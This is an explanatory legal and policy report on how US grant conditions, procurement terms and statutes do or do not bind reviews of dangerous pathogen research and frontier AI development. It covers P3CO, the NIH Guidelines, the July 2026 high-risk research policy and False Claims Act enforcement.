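# Funding conditions and statutes as the legal basis for reviewing dangerous research and frontier AI

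## What makes a research review binding

A research review is an assessment of the risks of a study or development project by someone who can stop it, change it or advise on it. University committees review experiments on people and animals, health agencies review work on dangerous pathogens, and some recent laws and bills call for similar scrutiny of the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI. Some reviews are mandatory and others are voluntary. In the United States, a scientist or company may have to submit to review because they accepted a grant, signed a government contract or are covered by a statute.

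A funding condition is a duty that a recipient accepts in return for a grant or other public money. When a university takes a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, it agrees to the terms of the award. If those terms require a safety review, the university must complete it or risk losing the money. A university that doesn't want to accept the terms can decline the grant. Some conditions, called institution-wide conditions, also cover work at the university that the government did not pay for.

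A procurement term is a duty in a contract under which the government buys goods or services. As with a funding condition, the duty comes in exchange for payment. But because the government is buying something for its own use, procurement terms usually cover the product and not the rest of the seller's research. Agencies can also sign other transaction agreements, which are federal agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules, with terms that the parties largely negotiate themselves.

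Legislation imposes a statutory duty on anyone who carries out a defined activity, whether or not they accept public money. They can avoid the duty only by giving up the activity. Some statutes also require a licence, which a person must obtain before starting and which the authorities can refuse or withdraw.

Voluntary promises are a fourth kind of commitment. Several AI companies have promised to let outsiders test their models before release, but a company can later change its mind, and usually nobody can force it to keep its word.

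A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a project under it, such as receiving a grant, holding a listed pathogen or training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Its reach is the set of people and projects it binds.

### P3CO

The best-known American example of review through funding is P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight). In October 2014 the government paused its funding for certain experiments on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses. *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), set out how an agency could lift its pause. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted its own version the same year, *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017). The HHS framework covered proposals likely to create, transfer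 or use an "enhanced" potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that had been made more transmissible or virulent and was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It excluded strains found in nature, surveillance and vaccine production. The agency considering the grant first judged the science, then referred the proposal to an HHS group with experts in biosafety, law, ethics and other fields. The group made a recommendation based on eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The funding agency made the final decision and wrote any safety measures into the award. Because P3CO was a procedure for deciding what to fund, it covered only funded work and could change an experiment only through the terms of an award. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity,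 a panel that advises the government, had urged it to consider oversight of all such research regardless of who paid, but OSTP put that question off until after a first evaluation of the policy. Later policies, most recently one of July 2026, have replaced P3CO.

### The source of a power and its reach

No statute set up the P3CO review, and OSTP's guidance did not bind even the agencies it addressed. But the lack of a statute does not by itself explain why private laboratories escaped review. Whether legislation created the reviewer's power is a separate question from whether the duty to undergo review depends on receiving funding or on doing a particular activity.

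The Risky Research Review Act, a Senate bill, would create a board inside the executive branch to review proposed federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. Although the board would be established by statute, a laboratory funded entirely with private money would not be subject to its review.

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins. Its power also comes from legislation, but it applies when someone has or handles a listed agent, so it binds a company spending its own money as much as a university on a grant. *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the programme as a partial exception in the United States, which has no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. Outside the programme, federal policy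 generally does not cover privately funded research.

It is hard for the executive branch to reach private work without new legislation. An agency can attach terms to the money it gives out, but it needs legal authority to command someone who has taken none. In the May 2025 executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, President Trump directed officials to write guidance on ending or suspending the money for federally funded work. For dangerous research without federal funding, he asked for a strategy within 180 days and told officials to put any gaps in their authority into a legislative proposal.

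The legal basis still matters, mainly for how long a review requirement lasts. A 2024 White House policy was due to replace P3CO on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace that policy. The Congressional Research Service reports that NIH then withdrew its notice on how to carry it out. A president cannot undo a statute by executive order. But putting P3CO into statute would not by itself have extended it to privately funded experiments. Congress would also have had to make review depend on something other than federal funding.

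### Four cases

Four imaginary projects make it easier to see whom each legal basis binds.

Case (a) is a grant-funded project at a university, which is the situation HHS designed P3CO for. HHS reports that its review group examined only four projects under the framework, all of which had passed NIH peer review. Two had passed in 2013 and were then held up by the funding pause. HHS reviewed them in 2018 and found them acceptable with changes, which were added to the award terms before NIH's infectious disease institute released the money in 2019. The other two reached the group in 2019 and 2024, and it judged their enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. The institute removed that work from the 2019 project and did not fund the 2024 project.

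Case (b) is a privately funded project at the same university. A refusal under P3CO only withheld federal funding, so nothing in P3CO itself would have stopped a university from running a rejected experiment on a foundation's money. An institution-wide condition can cover such an experiment because the university risks losing federal funds for its other work. Trump's 2025 order moves toward this approach by calling for institutions with federal funding to report dangerous gain-of-function research, including, as far as the law permits, research without federal funding.

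Case (c) is a company that has no grants but sells to the government. Grant terms do not bind it, but a contract can, within the contract's scope and for as long as the company wants the business.

Of the three legal bases, only a statute can bind a company that receives no government money (case (d)). Without a statute, a review depends on the company's own promise.

The table shows which kinds of rule can reach each case, supposing that officials or legislators have written one broadly enough.

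| Case | Condition on the project's grant | Institution-wide condition | Procurement term | Statutory duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Grant-funded university project | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| (b) Privately paid project, same university | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| (c) Company that sells to the government | No | No | Yes, within the contract | Yes |
| (d) Company with no government money | No | No | No | Yes |

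### Who pays for frontier AI

Private companies pay for most frontier AI, and they spend far more than the government does. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up the 2026 capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft expected as of their third-quarter results in October, and got $720–740 billion. Amazon accounts for about $220 billion, Alphabet for $195–205 billion, Microsoft for about $170 billion and Meta for $135–145 billion. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft.

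The president's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $2.8 billion for AI research and development across the federal agencies that report such spending, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). That is less than in recent years. The council's tables add up to about $3.9 billion of actual funding for 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion for 2025. The four companies' capital spending is about 170 times the 2025 figure and more than 250 times the 2026 request.

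The federal totals are probably somewhat too low. The tables list no spending by the National Security Agency or by IARPA, the intelligence services' research agency, so any AI research they fund would add to the totals. The White House also pledged $5 billion in 2026 for AI in government-backed science, but some of that may already be counted, because *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, in Scientific American, says the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. Even if all of it were new and the agencies spent it in a single year, the total would be under $8 billion.

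The bigger problem with the comparison is that private capital spending covers much more than research. It pays for long-lived assets, here mostly chips, servers and data centres. Alphabet said that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and the rest to data centres. The machines that train new models also run search engines and serve cloud customers. Not all of the money is for computing, either. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. None of the four companies says how much of its total went to training frontier models. If the share were only 5%, which is an illustration and not an estimate, it would still come to at least $36 billion, more than eight times the federal figure for 2025.

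A single developer's accounts allow a closer comparison. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than three times what the White House requested for all federal AI research for the whole year. This figure, too, combines training with the cost of running models for customers. The money came from investors and customers. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, as Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports, and took in $16.3 billion in revenue in those six months. Adding its computing bill to the capital spending above would count some money twice, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power and part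 of the bill pays for their machines.

NIH and the National Science Foundation account for about 45% of the 2026 request, and both mainly fund researchers at universities and similar institutions. A review condition on every federal AI grant would therefore mostly affect case (a), not the companies that train the largest models. The National Science and Technology Council describes federal AI research as intended to complement what industry does.

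The leading American AI companies mostly belong in case (c). Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud computing to federal agencies, and in the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. These companies do not rely on research grants to build their models, so of the two bases that depend on public money, only a contract gives the government much leverage over them.

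Anthropic shows how loose that hold can be. In early 2026 it refused a Pentagon demand to drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in March the government designated it a supply chain risk. The designation led to the cancellation of its military contracts and barred other Pentagon contractors from using its technology, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper report that relays Al Jazeera and Reuters. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that a California court struck down a parallel designation in August, but a federal appeals court upheld this one in September by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. For now it falls somewhere between cases (c) and (d), and the Pentagon has given up whatever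 leverage the cancelled contracts offered over how the company tests its models.

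## Review as a condition of a research grant

A federal research grant in the United States is usually an agreement between an agency and an institution. A professor writes the application and runs the experiments, but the university receives the money and accepts the terms. A funding condition is one of those terms, so the university, and not only the professor, must comply with it.

A grant condition can cover only the funded project or the whole institution that receives the money. Under a project-level condition, a grant for a virus experiment requires a safety review of that experiment only. Under an institution-wide condition, the same grant also creates duties for experiments funded by others. An agency can set such a condition because its grantee is the university, which has authority over all its laboratories.

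### From one project to the whole institution

The oldest example is the NIH Guidelines, which NIH issued nearly fifty years ago for experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined together from different sources. NIH (2026) describes the Guidelines as a term of award for NIH-supported institutions that do research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Each institution registers with NIH a local panel, called an Institutional Biosafety Committee, that reviews the experiments. The institution also reports significant accidents and violations within thirty days. The rules cover all such work on campus, whoever pays for it, so they bind case (b) as well as case (a). Companies without NIH support don't have to follow them, although some do voluntarily.

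NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, contains a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines with a broader rule covering biohazards in general, including unmodified germs that cause human disease. If an institution received any NIH funding, the policy would cover all its laboratory research on biohazards, "irrespective of the source of funding". An official of each institution would sign an assurance of compliance, which would need NIH's approval and last four years. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. It would still not cover institutions without NIH funding, but NIH asked commenters how it might encourage them to comply voluntarily.

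The government used a narrower version of the same method in its 2014 policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate science whose results someone could readily use to cause serious harm. A 2012 policy had required federal agencies to look for such research in the work they funded, and the 2014 policy extended that duty to universities. It covered any American institution that received federal money for life sciences research of any kind and worked with any of fifteen listed pathogens and toxins, even if no federal money paid for the work with the listed agent. The institution had to check whether the experiment fell into one of seven types, such as making a pathogen resistant to drugs. If it did and the risks were serious enough, the institution had to draw up a plan for limiting them. The policy therefore covered case (b), but only for the fifteen listed agents, which included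 the smallpox virus but no coronavirus.

From 2017, P3CO applied alongside the 2014 policy. The 2014 policy required a university to review an experiment on a listed agent even if a foundation funded it, but P3CO's federal review of experiments that might start a pandemic still depended on who funded them.

NIH told its grantees that the 2024 policy merged the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules. COGR, an association of research universities, wrote that the policy "vastly expands" the range of agents and experiments that need review. After President Trump ordered the policy's replacement in May 2025, the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

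NIH told researchers in its *Implementation Update* of 18 June 2025 that it was terminating or suspending support for dangerous gain-of-function research. A University of Maine summary quotes the notice as also covering "unfunded collaborations/projects", apparently meaning work in which NIH takes part without paying.

### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year later. It is dated 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. Federal agencies may no longer fund any dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF). The policy also restricts federally funded research abroad and bans it in countries of concern.

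DGOF is research on a biological agent that meets two tests. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread;
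- changing which hosts it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

A footnote places mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image molecules, under the heading of harmfulness.

Officials no longer work from a list of pathogens, so research on a coronavirus can't avoid review just because the virus is unlisted, but the change leaves more to judgement. Many ordinary experiments alter a microbe's hosts or its resistance to a drug, and experts can disagree about whether a given one could damage public health, agriculture or the economy. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) reports the American Society for Microbiology's complaints that the policy defines its categories broadly and that ending such research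 would hurt the country's response to outbreaks. A RAND working paper, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), recommends that agencies adopt a transparent framework with defined, objective criteria for DGOF. Clear criteria would help investigators classify their work, but criteria as broad as the current definition would not satisfy the microbiologists.

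This also changes the purpose of review. Under P3CO, HHS could approve an experiment that enhanced a pathogen if the benefits justified the risks. That whole category is now off limits, and federal reviewers have to make sure that projects in a neighbouring category, potential DGOF, do not cross into it. Potential DGOF is research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious harm. An outcome counts if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". One footnote calls for weighing a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, against the possible harm, and it is unclear whether a large enough benefit would take a project out of the definition.

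### From the investigator's attestation to the award

Under the U.S. Government policy, the principal investigator, the scientist who would lead the project, must decide before applying for federal money whether the proposal is DGOF or potential DGOF, and attest to the answer in writing. If it may be either, the investigator must also prepare a first analysis of risks and benefits with an institutional review entity, a university committee of at least five people who know enough life science to judge the work and have no conflict of interest in it. The university separately attests that the investigator has classified the proposal correctly, and a designated official certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

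The funding agency reads the attestations for the proposals it is considering and looks for dangerous work that investigators have not flagged. If it is interested in a project with potential DGOF, it asks the investigator and the university committee for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must include changes to the experiment that keep it from becoming DGOF, and safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on laboratory access.

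The agency sends these documents to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. The panel is independent of the applicant more than of the government, since the funding agencies set it up. Its members are officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It should make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable". In an emergency, or for work critical to national security, an agency can ask for an expedited review, which should take at most 30 days. The policy has no default outcome for a late recommendation, so the proposal presumably waits.

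After the recommendation, the funding agency makes the final decision. Before funding the project, it must confirm that the investigator and the university committee accept the terms, including the mitigation plan. The committee then checks the work at least once a year. An investigator who finds that a project may have become DGOF must stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours.

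The review process depends heavily on the investigator's first answer about whether the research meets the definition. A "yes" brings months of delay and perhaps a refusal, so investigators have a reason to read the definition narrowly. But agencies forward both positive and negative attestations to the panel, which may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year. An institution can lose its federal research money over a deliberately false answer. Whether this is enough to make investigators err on the side of caution will depend on how many audits the panel carries out.

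### Work that the government does not pay for

The ban and the federal review apply only to federally funded projects, but the U.S. Government policy also imposes some institution-wide duties. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences research must evaluate all of its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever funds it. Once a year, it must report any DGOF or potential DGOF with non-federal funding to its main federal funder in the life sciences.

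This annual report is only a disclosure, so the institution does not have to ask permission, wait for a reply or stop the work. Officials "strongly encouraged" such institutions to create procedures for preventing and stopping DGOF, but did not require them to. This policy allows a university to use a foundation's money for an experiment that no federal agency could fund, provided that it reports the experiment. Other rules, such as those on select agents, may still apply.

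The president's 2025 order called for a public source of information about the dangerous research that institutions report, as far as the law and the protection of intellectual property allow. The policy provides less openness than that. Agencies will treat reports on non-federal work as proprietary business information where appropriate, and will include them in annual reports to White House officials. The public report that the policy requires covers the review body's recommendations on federal proposals.

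The policy is unclear about which universities need a review committee. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that one passage requires a committee only at institutions that propose or support federally funded work with DGOF potential, while another requires one at every institution with federal life sciences funding. A small college whose only such funding is a grant for counting birds would need a committee under the second passage but not the first.

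The conditions can also apply to companies. The policy's definition of a research institution includes corporations, and agencies are to put compliance terms into life sciences research contracts and other transaction agreements as well as grants. A drug company that does research for the government under contract would therefore take on much the same duties as a university. Selling the government software or office furniture does not bring a company under the policy.

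Institutions without any federal funding, case (d), have no duty. Under the U.S. Government policy they are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, with a warning that failure to do so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting". The warning is a weak condition on money the institution has not yet received, so it gives a start-up that hopes for a federal contract a reason to comply, but not a company that never expects one. It is also hard to see how an agency would learn of a failure, since these institutions report to nobody. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya, who wrote that one principle of the policy is that "the entirety of the biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks", but the enforceable duties cover only the part of that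 enterprise that takes federal money.

Scientists may use federal money for work done entirely on computers, including building software and models and designing novel biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent from such a design, if the result would be DGOF or potential DGOF. A federally funded team could therefore train an AI model to design more transmissible viruses without breaching the ban, as long as the designs stayed on the computer. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

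The government concedes in the policy's first footnote that stopping all DGOF research, and all funding of it by American entities, would need "additional statutory action".

Congress could also make the funding condition much harsher. GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, describes a February 2025 Senate bill that would ban federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research. A university would have to choose between that work and its federal grants, but the ban would not affect a private laboratory that receives no grants.

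The table shows the cases in which each rule is binding, or was binding while in force. It omits the 2024 policy because Trump ordered it replaced before it took effect.

| Rule | (a) Grant-funded university project | (b) Privately paid project, same university | (c) Company that sells to the government | (d) Company with no government money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH Guidelines | Yes, if it uses recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Yes, on the same test | Only if NIH supports its research | No |
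| 2014 dual-use policy | Yes, for 15 agents | Yes, for 15 agents | Only if it does federally funded life sciences research | No |
| P3CO | Yes | No | Only for research that HHS funds | No |
| July 2026 ban and federal review | Yes | No | Only for life sciences research that an agency funds | No |
| July 2026 duties to evaluate and report | Evaluation only | Both | Only if it does federally funded life sciences research | No |

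### What agencies have put in place

Agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, counting from the date on the policy. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biology societies, counts from the policy's release instead, which moves the deadlines to 26 October and 25 November. Both deadlines had passed by early December on either count. But another passage of the policy gives departments 180 days to issue guidance, until 16 January 2027. Universities have the same 180 days to set up their committees, and agencies have the same 180 days to write the new terms into awards.

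NIH seems to have missed the November date. In mid-November its web page *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) still listed guidance as due within 120 days. On 24 November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. There also seems to be no public announcement of the review body. The agencies may have set it up, but if so they have done little to tell the scientists whose proposals it is supposed to judge.

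The delay affects researchers whose projects NIH identified as potential DGOF under its 2025 notices. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), these projects stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist. Some have probably been waiting for about a year and a half. Meanwhile, acceptable projects are held up along with unacceptable ones.

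The government has made even less visible progress on its plan for research outside federal funding. Section 5 of the White House order called for a strategy and a legislative proposal by 1 November 2025, but no strategy appears to be public. Under the July 2026 policy, issued more than eight months after that deadline, an interagency working group is still to explore regulatory, legislative or other actions. The law firm Jones Day (2026) also described this work as yet to come in a newsletter of 17 November. The order did not require officials to publish the legislative proposal, so they may have given one to the president in private.

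### The Boston University coronavirus

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a preprint about a chimeric coronavirus they had made by putting the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of SARS-CoV-2. In mice engineered to be vulnerable to the virus, Omicron caused mild illness, the chimera killed 80% of the animals, and the early strain killed all of them.

An official at NIH's infectious disease institute, Emily Erbelding, told the news site STAT that neither the team's grant applications nor its progress reports had described this experiment. The institute would have wanted to discuss it in advance, she said, and could have referred it to HHS for review under P3CO if it met the definition. The university replied that it had itself paid for the experiment, and that the preprint acknowledged federal grants because they had supported tools, platforms and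 a shared instrument that the team used. It also denied that the work was gain-of-function research, because the chimera was less deadly than the early strain.

Both sides could be right about the money, because a university can pay for a particular experiment while federal grants have paid for much of the staff, equipment and materials that make it possible. P3CO worked best for experiments that scientists described in a proposal, and was a poor fit for those a university later decided to run with its own money.

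The university's biosafety committee and Boston's public health commission did approve the experiment. The NIH Guidelines require the committee's approval at an NIH-funded institution, whoever pays for the experiment. But there was no federal review of whether anyone should do the experiment at all. The 2014 dual-use policy did not provide one, because SARS-CoV-2 was not among its fifteen agents.

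The July 2026 rules would settle only part of the dispute. Boston University receives federal life sciences money, so it would have to evaluate the experiment against the definitions even if it paid for all the work itself. If the work counted as DGOF or potential DGOF, the university would have to include it in its annual report, which federal officials might not read until the experiment was over. The ban and the federal review would still depend on whether the work was "federally funded", a term the U.S. Government policy does not define. The policy's definition of life sciences research includes money for building high-containment laboratories, so a university that received such money is a federally funded institution, but it is unclear whether every experiment in the building is federally funded.

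The university's other argument would also come up again. The chimera was deadlier in mice than Omicron but less deadly than the early strain, so whether the researchers had made "the biological agent" more harmful depends on which parent it is compared with. The policy has no rule for choosing, so an investigator could truthfully answer "no" by citing the early strain, and an auditor could just as truthfully reach the opposite answer by citing Omicron.

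### The horsepox synthesis

In July 2017 the journal Science reported that a team at the University of Alberta in Canada, led by the virologist David Evans, had rebuilt the horsepox virus, which scientists believe is extinct in nature, from DNA fragments ordered by mail. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company that hoped to make a safer smallpox vaccine, paid the cost of about $100,000. Horsepox is not a known danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that publishing the method would help someone recreate the smallpox virus.

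No American funding condition blocked the horsepox synthesis or required a review of it, because a company, Tonix, had paid for the work, the laboratory was in Canada, and horsepox was not on the 2014 list. Today the work would match one of the seven outcomes, the recreation of an extinct agent. It could also meet the test of serious harm, because the U.S. Government policy counts dangerous information as a possible source of harm. An American agency that classified the work as DGOF could not fund it. But Tonix had not asked for a grant, and the government could only encourage a company that took no federal money to set up a review.

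The result could be different if either party had federal money for other research. The policy does not limit its definition of a research institution to the United States, so as worded it would require a Canadian university with an NIH grant to report such a project every year, whoever paid for it. The 2025 White House order called for every life sciences award to include a certification that the recipient does not fund dangerous gain-of-function research abroad in breach of the order. If the company had such an award, the certification would have covered a payment like this one. The July 2026 policy does not list the certification among its terms for new awards, and it is unclear whether agencies will add it anyway.

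A related condition applies to buying DNA. Under NIH guidance issued on 13 November 2026, as summarised by Harvard Medical School, federally funded institutions have until 13 July 2027 to comply with a requirement to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. The deadline for benchtop machines that make the material is 11 October 2027. The government can influence suppliers that take no grants because many of their customers are federally funded. But a private laboratory can still order from a supplier that does not screen. The unpublished strategy was supposed, among other things, to deliver screening outside federally funded settings.

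A statute would not automatically have covered the horsepox experiment either. If Congress had required a licence for such work in American laboratories, the team in Alberta would not have needed one. To cover the project, Congress would also have had to regulate the American company's payment. The footnote in the July 2026 policy mentions both research and funding by American entities.

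## How grant conditions are enforced, and what the law lets them demand

A federal agency enforces a grant condition mainly by withholding money. Under the general federal rules on grants, an agency that finds a breach can hold back payments, refuse to cover particular costs, suspend the award or terminate it. Suspension stops the money temporarily, usually while the recipient fixes a problem or the agency investigates. Termination ends the award early. The recipient generally does not have to repay money it has already spent properly, but it loses the rest, which in a laboratory often pays people's salaries.

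An agency can also bar a recipient from future awards, which is called debarment. Ordinary debarment covers grants and contracts across the whole government and usually lasts no more than three years. The July 2026 policy on dangerous biological research allows up to five years, but only for life sciences funding, so a university that broke the policy might still be able to apply for a physics grant. The policy is less specific about existing awards, and lets agencies revoke "ongoing federal funding" without mentioning the field.

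The policy makes these sanctions fairly easy to trigger. An agency may treat one scientist's violation as a violation by the whole university. Failing to recognise and report dangerous research that nobody had planned can also lead to five years of ineligibility, in principle even for an honest mistake. But agencies do not have to impose these sanctions, and can do so only as far as existing law allows.

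### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim or statement to obtain federal money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A liable defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim of between $14,308 and $28,619 under the Justice Department's 2025 inflation adjustment. A private whistleblower, such as a laboratory technician, can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

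Suppose a private university wins a five-year, $2 million grant after its investigator attests that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), knowing that it is. Because the attestation helped secure the award, a court could treat every later request for payment as a false claim. If the university requests payment quarterly, it would make 20 claims, and the penalties alone would total between $286,160 and $572,380.

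Damages depend on how much the government lost. In *United States ex rel. Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012), a case about an NIH training grant at Cornell's medical school, a federal appeals court counted the full amount paid as the loss because the government had not received the kind of training it had paid for. The government could make a similar argument about DGOF, since it would not have funded the project if it had known the truth. The university might reply that the loss was smaller because it had delivered useful science.

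| Government's loss | Tripled damages | Penalties | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole grant, $2 million | $6 million | $286,160–572,380 | About $6.3–6.6 million |
| Half the grant, $1 million | $3 million | $286,160–572,380 | About $3.3–3.6 million |
| Nothing | $0 | $286,160–572,380 | About $0.3–0.6 million |
| Company with no federal money, so no claims | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under the False Claims Act, a university that reports its own violation within 30 days of learning of it and cooperates fully may owe double damages instead of triple. State universities face less risk from whistleblowers. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000) that private whistleblowers cannot use the Act to sue a state, and lower courts have applied this to many state universities.

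The last row of the table describes a company in case (d), with no government money. It has no award for an agency to suspend, and ineligibility for grants doesn't affect it if it never wanted one. It also makes no claims for payment, so it can't owe triple damages for a false one. An AI developer that pays for its models with investors' money could decline to make the same attestation without breaking any law. If it also sells to the government, it could be liable for a false statement in a contract, but only in connection with those sales.

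A company that has won federal money can sometimes decline it. Neenan (2026), in *SpaceX Declines BEAD Winnings, Wants to Serve Locations at No Cost*, reports that SpaceX gave up about $738 million in federal broadband grants in November because it objected to the states' financial reporting requirements and penalties for default. SpaceX still agreed to service standards and performance tests. It stayed in the program with a $0 award, which stops federal grants from going to its competitors in the rural areas it won. The government therefore kept some leverage by offering a benefit other than money.

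### Why calling a condition "material" does not settle the matter

The Act covers only false statements that are material, meaning that they would tend to influence, or could influence, the government's decision to pay. The July 2026 policy is meant to settle the question of materiality in advance. Agencies are supposed to include in every life sciences award a term in which the recipient confirms that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions.

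The Supreme Court considered requirements labelled as conditions of payment in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A teenager had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where some staff lacked the required licences or supervision, and the clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The justices ruled unanimously that a provider can be liable for billing the government while concealing such a violation, but only if the violation is material, a standard they called "demanding". The label is evidence that a requirement is material but does not decide the question. Courts also consider how the government responds when it learns of violations. The requirement is probably material if the government usually refuses to pay, but paying in full despite knowing of a violation is strong evidence that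 it is not.

A university accused of a false attestation could therefore look for cases in which NIH knew of similar errors and kept paying. A lie about whether a project would create a deadlier virus would probably still be material, since agencies may not fund that research at all. It would be harder to show that a late annual report about a foundation's project was material, particularly if agencies come to routinely overlook late reports.

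The government would also have to prove that the university knew its statement was false. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this depends on what the defendant actually believed, rather than on whether a lawyer can later find a reasonable reading of the rule that would excuse the statement. This matters because the definition of DGOF is loose. The Boston University researchers said that their chimeric coronavirus was less dangerous than one of its parents. That argument would be a good defence if the investigator sincerely believed it took the experiment outside the definition, but not if they privately thought the experiment was covered.

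### Enforcement in practice

The government has imposed few sanctions for breaking pathogen or biosafety conditions. It does not seem to have publicly terminated a grant or debarred anyone for evading the P3CO review, which dealt with only four projects. This could mean that scientists complied or that nobody was looking for violations.

The NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA have a longer enforcement record. In 1981 NIH penalised Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, for putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without approval, and he lost some of his grant money. Most enforcement is much milder and begins with the institution reporting its own accidents. Institutions must now tell NIH immediately about any potential exposure in a high-containment laboratory, and the public can request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. NIH usually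 appears to ask for corrections rather than cut off the money.

The best-known grantee to be punished is EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that used an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. As a condition of the grant, NIH required EcoHealth to stop and report immediately if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. NIH later concluded that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly. EcoHealth disagreed, saying it had described the experiment in its 2018 progress report. EcoHealth also submitted a later report about two years after it was due. HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and debarred it for five years in January 2025, almost seven years after the 2018 report.

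NIH had already terminated the grant in April 2020, amid a political dispute over the origins of COVID-19, saying the project no longer matched the agency's priorities. In 2023 the HHS inspector general found the termination improper because NIH had not given a valid reason or told EcoHealth how to appeal. The eventual sanction was severe but came far too late to affect the experiments.

False Claims Act cases have mostly concerned other kinds of misconduct. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle allegations that it had used a researcher's falsified data in grant applications and reports. A more relevant precedent may be a 2025 settlement in which Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 over claims that it had neglected cybersecurity requirements in defence contracts. There does not seem to be a comparable public case about biosafety.

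### When a condition needs authority from Congress

The Constitution gives Congress control over federal spending, so an agency can attach a condition to a grant only if legislation allows it, either explicitly or by letting the agency choose the terms. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a federal appeals court ruled that the president could not deny grants to cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers without authorization from Congress.

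Agencies that fund research have more freedom, because Congress has given them wide discretion over which projects to support, including the discretion to reject an experiment as too dangerous. Congress has also told the White House science office to maintain a policy on enhanced pathogens, and the U.S. Government policy cites that law as well as President Trump's 2025 order. But the law concerns research proposed for federal funding, so the duty to report an experiment funded by a foundation has to rest on the agencies' more general power to set terms for the institutions they fund, which seems a less secure basis.

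### Limits on conditions for private recipients

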